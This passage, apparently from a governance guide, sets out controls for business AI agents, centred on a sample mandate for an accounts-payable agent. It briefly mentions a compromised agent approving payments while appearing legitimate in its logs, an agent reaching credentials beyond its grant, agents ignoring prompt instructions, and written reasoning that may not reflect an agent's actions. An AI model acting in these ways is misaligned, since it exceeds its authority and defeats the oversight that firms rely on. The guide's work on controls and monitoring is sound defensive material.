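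Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recommends human approval for actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual for the agent, and it counts payments as irreversible. Read literally, this would require approval for even small payments, but IMDA also describes a looser arrangement in which only payments above a set amount need it. IMDA accepts that people can't continuously oversee every agent once a firm has many.

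The US work is narrower and less advanced. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, set out questions for a possible project at the standards agency NIST. How should an agent prove that it has authority for a particular action? How can a firm link that action to the person who approved it? The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In November, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's page, offered a summary of the comments but no finished guide. ("SI" is a US government term for AI.)

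Firms can already use the joint guidance on adopting agents that six cybersecurity agencies from five countries published on 1 May (CISA, 2026). NIST's *Back to the Future* also argues that existing standards let firms give agents short-lived credentials with narrow access.

### An owner and an account

A named owner is useful if the same person can change what the agent does and expects to answer for it. IMDA recommends only that organisations tie each agent's identity to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. A supervising agent can't answer for a mistake, and a department is hard to reach outside working hours if a payment run has to be stopped, so a firm should also name a person and a deputy.

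One person may not be able to answer for everything. PwC Singapore splits responsibility for the report-drafting agents that IMDA describes. The business owner is accountable for how the firm uses the system, a risk team advises on controls, a technical team builds it and watches for changes to the model, and the people who use the drafts check them. This makes sense because a finance manager can't be expected to notice that a supplier has updated its model. But it creates gaps between teams. For example, the technical team might install a new model without telling the reviewers, who would then keep checking for the old model's mistakes.

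The agent also needs its own account. If it logs in as a clerk called Maria, the records will show that she made its payments, and nobody will be able to tell her mistakes from the agent's. NIST reports that people commonly share their credentials with agents. IMDA says that nobody should be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves.

"Least privilege" means giving an agent only the access it needs for its job. This is easier for an agent that matches invoices than for one that does whatever a team asks, and Booth and colleagues list agents with unpredictable tasks as an open problem. Least privilege also fails if the agent can reach other credentials, as happened at PocketOS, so a firm has to remove forgotten passwords and tokens too.

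### Limits by value and reversibility

The simplest limit is an amount of money. If the agent may pay invoices below $1,000 without approval, one mistaken payment will cost less than $1,000. But a dishonest supplier could send 20 invoices for $950 each and collect $19,000, so the firm also needs a cap on the total paid to each supplier. Spending limits don't prevent some of the most dangerous actions, such as changing a supplier's bank details, which costs nothing but could send every later payment to a thief.

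Rules based on reversibility cover such cases better. Deloitte cites Amazon's distinction between "one-way doors", decisions that are hard to undo and deserve careful thought, and "two-way doors", reversible decisions that people can make quickly. Dayos, an automation company described in IMDA's framework, similarly scored each type of internal IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step.

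| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve them once the user confirms; a reviewer audits some of them biweekly |
| 30% | Corrections to links between systems | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes, changes to live software | Nothing |

Dayos classes the first group as fully reversible, which is questionable for access requests. The company can withdraw access that the agent wrongly granted, but the user may already have read something confidential, such as a salary list. The user's confirmation is no safeguard either, because the user is the one who wanted access.

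IMDA prefers limits enforced by software over instructions in a prompt, which an agent may ignore. A payment system that rejects anything over $1,000 works even if the agent has misunderstood its instructions.

### Approval steps

An approval step lets a person stop a mistake before it does harm, but only if they can spot it. IMDA recommends keeping requests short and stating the risk clearly. Short requests are quicker to read, but they leave out most of what could reveal an error. A budget owner who sees "Invoice matches order, low risk, approve?" cannot check either claim from the request alone. A better request would be just as short but show the invoice and the order alongside it.

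The timing of human checks also matters. At Bank of Singapore, agents draft memos about where clients' wealth came from. IMDA reports that people check the work both after the agents have assessed the financial documents and at the end. The earlier check helps because a wrong income figure is easier to spot next to the tax return than in a finished memo.

People become careless when agents ask for approval too often. NIST compares this to hackers sending someone so many login prompts that the person eventually approves one. It mentions letting people approve a plan for the agent's actions in advance, which would reduce the number of requests. This works if the plan is specific. Approving a plan as vague as "Pay this month's invoices" would give the person no real control over what the agent does.

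IMDA suggests detecting rubber-stamping by tracking how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond. Both measures are ambiguous. For example, reviewers would also rarely overrule a very good agent. IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from the others', but this would single out a reviewer who reads the documents if the other nine on the team approve everything unread.

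### Sampling and escalation

Checking a random sample of finished work shows how often an agent makes mistakes when nobody is approving its actions. If an agent makes 800 small payments a month and gets 2% of them wrong, a clerk who checks 50 and catches 60% of the errors in that sample has about a 46% chance of finding at least one of the month's 16 errors. If the error rate rises to 6%, the chance is 84%.

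Random sampling often misses rare problems. If a supplier sends one false invoice a month, each has only a one in 16 chance of being sampled. The clerk should therefore also check some suspicious payments, such as those just below the agent's limit.

Escalation often depends on the agent recognising that a case is unusual. Simple triggers that don't rely on its judgement, such as a new supplier or a missing delivery record, are safer. The firm also has to decide what happens if nobody replies. If a payment goes out automatically after two days without a reply, the firm is treating silence as approval, when the manager may only have been busy.

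Agents can also conflict with each other. IMDA gives the example of a customer service agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly and a revenue protection agent that blocks large ones. Somebody with authority over both has to decide, or the customer will get conflicting answers.

### Logs, stopping and undoing

An agent's log should show what the agent did, who permitted it and what information it relied on. The six-month minimum in Article 26 of the EU AI Act would be too short for an agent that handles payments, because an auditor may not look at a payment until the following year. The agent should not be able to edit its own log.

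Even a complete log can be misleading. Enterprise Security Tech describes a scenario from the joint guidance in which a compromised agent with too much access approves payments while looking legitimate in the records. Every entry is accurate, and the agent had permission for each action. To find the problem, reviewers have to compare the log with something outside it, such as what the firm ordered. IMDA warns that an agent's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions, so the actions themselves still need to be logged.

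A stop button prevents further damage, but it doesn't repair what the agent has already done and can cause new problems. If someone stops a payment run halfway and nobody knows which payments went out, restarting it may pay some suppliers twice. Stopping the run safely would mean holding all unsent payments and listing those already sent. The firm also needs to cancel the agent's credentials, because anyone who has copied a long-lived access key can keep using it after the agent is off.

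Undoing an agent's actions works best if the firm builds in a delay, for instance by holding payments overnight, and has somebody check the payments before the money leaves.

### A mandate for the accounts-payable agent

The sample mandate below is for the firm in the earlier example, which receives 1,000 invoices a month, 800 of them for less than $1,000. It lets Heath Ledger pay small matching invoices alone so that the manager has time to read the rest. The agent in the example by Wiles and colleagues can't do this. The amounts are illustrative.

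| Subject | Clause | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The head of accounts payable answers for the agent's work and can change its instructions or switch it off. A named deputy takes over when she is away. | Judgement |
| May do alone | Read invoices, orders and delivery records, match them, request missing documents and draft memos. | Judgement |
| May do alone | Pay an invoice under $1,000 that matches its order and delivery record, if the firm has already paid that supplier at that bank account. Limits: $3,000 per supplier per month and $15,000 per day in total. | Judgement |
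| Needs consent | A manager signs all other payments, with the invoice and order on screen, in batches of at most 20. | Weak experimental support for small batches; otherwise judgement |
| Needs consent | The budget owner settles price differences. The agent asks what price she agreed before showing its recommendation. | Judgement |
| Forbidden | Adding suppliers, changing bank details, splitting payments, changing its own limits, or using any login but its own. Software blocks these where possible. | Judgement, informed by incidents |
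| Escalation | After two working days without an answer, a question goes to the owner. The payment stays on hold. | Judgement |
| Sampling | Each month, a clerk who approves no payments checks 50 random small ones against the original documents. | Statistics; the number is a judgement |
| Testing reviewers | Each month, the owner adds ten false invoices to the manager's queue. The software won't pay them even if he signs. | Experimental support as a way to measure checking |
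| Logs | The firm keeps records of actions, approvals and blocked attempts until the auditors have finished with that year's accounts. | Judgement |
| Stop and undo | Anyone in finance may pause the agent. Payments wait overnight, and a pause holds them. | Judgement, informed by incidents |
| Authority grows | After 300 sampled payments in a row without an error, and 100 correct invoices between $1,000 and $1,500, the owner may raise the limit to $1,500. | Statistics; the thresholds are judgements |
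| Authority shrinks | After a new model, a new tool or two errors in a month's sample, the manager also signs small payments until he has checked 150 without finding an error. | Statistics; the thresholds are judgements |

The evidence for small batches is that Anthropic's paid testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session, though this may partly reflect which testers got that far. The case for planting errors is stronger, because both that experiment and the one by Wiles and colleagues used planted errors to show how much reviewers missed. Neither experiment tested whether planting errors makes people check better. Ten planted errors a month are too few to judge a manager by, so the owner should combine at least three months' results.

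The other clauses may still be right. A clause that denies an agent access to bank details doesn't need an experiment, because without access the agent can't change them. An experiment would be more useful for clauses that depend on how people respond, such as the one that has the agent ask for a price before showing its recommendation.

The planted invoices add half an hour to the manager's ten hours of monthly checking, and re-examining the agent after an update takes another seven and a half hours. A firm that updates its agent every month would have to set aside this extra time or accept a weaker check.

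The rule for growth is deliberately strict. If 300 checks find no errors, the error rate is probably at most 1% if the clerk catches every error, or about 1.7% if she catches 60% of them. At 50 checks a month, this takes six months. The additional 100 invoices matter because accuracy on small payments is weak evidence of accuracy on larger ones.

The two-error rule for shrinking can be slow to catch a decline. With the same clerk, an agent that gets 6% of its small payments wrong would trigger it in about 54% of months, so the firm would take about two months on average to notice. An agent with a 1% error rate would trigger it by chance in about 4% of months. Acting on a single error would catch a decline sooner but cause more false alarms.

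### How many organisations have such rules

Few organisations think they excel at managing AI in decisions. Deloitte's 2026 Global Human Capital Trends survey, conducted with Oxford Economics, covered more than 9,000 business and human resources leaders in 89 countries. It found that 64% considered the issue very important to their success and a similar share were taking steps to address it, but only 5% thought they were leading the way. The survey also found that 60% of executives regularly used AI to support their decisions.

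Organisations outside the 5% may still handle AI well. "Leading the way" implies a comparison with others, and most organisations can't be ahead of the majority. The question also covers AI in decisions generally, so a company with excellent rules for its one invoice agent might still not call itself a leader.

Deloitte does not report how many organisations have rules for agents in force. The closest figures are from the BCG and KPMG surveys, which cover clear guidance and formal systems for managing AI. Neither survey shows whether the rules specify who may stop an agent or whether people follow them.

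### When review is only a formality

Critics of mandatory human review argue that it can protect the organisation more than the people affected by its decisions. A firm that puts a person at the end of an automated process can claim that a human decided. If the decision is wrong, the firm can blame that person, who may have had only 30 seconds to decide and a summary written by the agent to rely on.

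In one of the European Commission's examples, people formally oversee the pay of ride-hailing drivers, but in practice an algorithm alone sets it, and appeals rarely change the outcome. In another, background-check software labels some job applicants high-risk, and employers may exclude them before a caseworker has read the file.

The Commission treats both systems as high-risk. Under its draft guidelines, adding a human in the loop does not by itself change a system's classification, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*. An employer therefore can't avoid Article 14 just by having someone sign off. It might still try to satisfy the law with a formality. IAPP describes teams that point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough to prove human oversight.

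Experiments support much of the criticism. The managers studied by Wiles and colleagues missed most of what researchers had planted, and so did Anthropic's paid testers. NIST adds that thoughtless approvals undermine the accountability they are meant to provide. The log correctly records that a person consented, which gives the false impression that the person considered the request.

Supporters of review reply that it works when reviewers have enough time, the right information and real power to refuse, so they see the failures as a reason to improve those conditions rather than abandon review. Deloitte quotes one leader who thinks the important question about AI in a workflow is "Who gets to disagree with it, and how fast?"

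The reply is plausible, but the experiments described here don't establish it. Wiles and colleagues gave every manager the same 20 minutes, and none of the experiments varied how freely reviewers could refuse. The condition about power is also the hardest to guarantee in a written rule. A manager may be formally allowed to reject any payment but know that each rejection brings a complaint from the supplier and a question from his boss.

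A firm can test which side is right about its own reviewers. If the manager catches 25 of 30 planted invoices, his signature is a safeguard. If he catches three, the firm could halve his queue, show him the original documents and test him again. If he does no better, it should stop counting his signature as a control and rely on tighter limits and delays.
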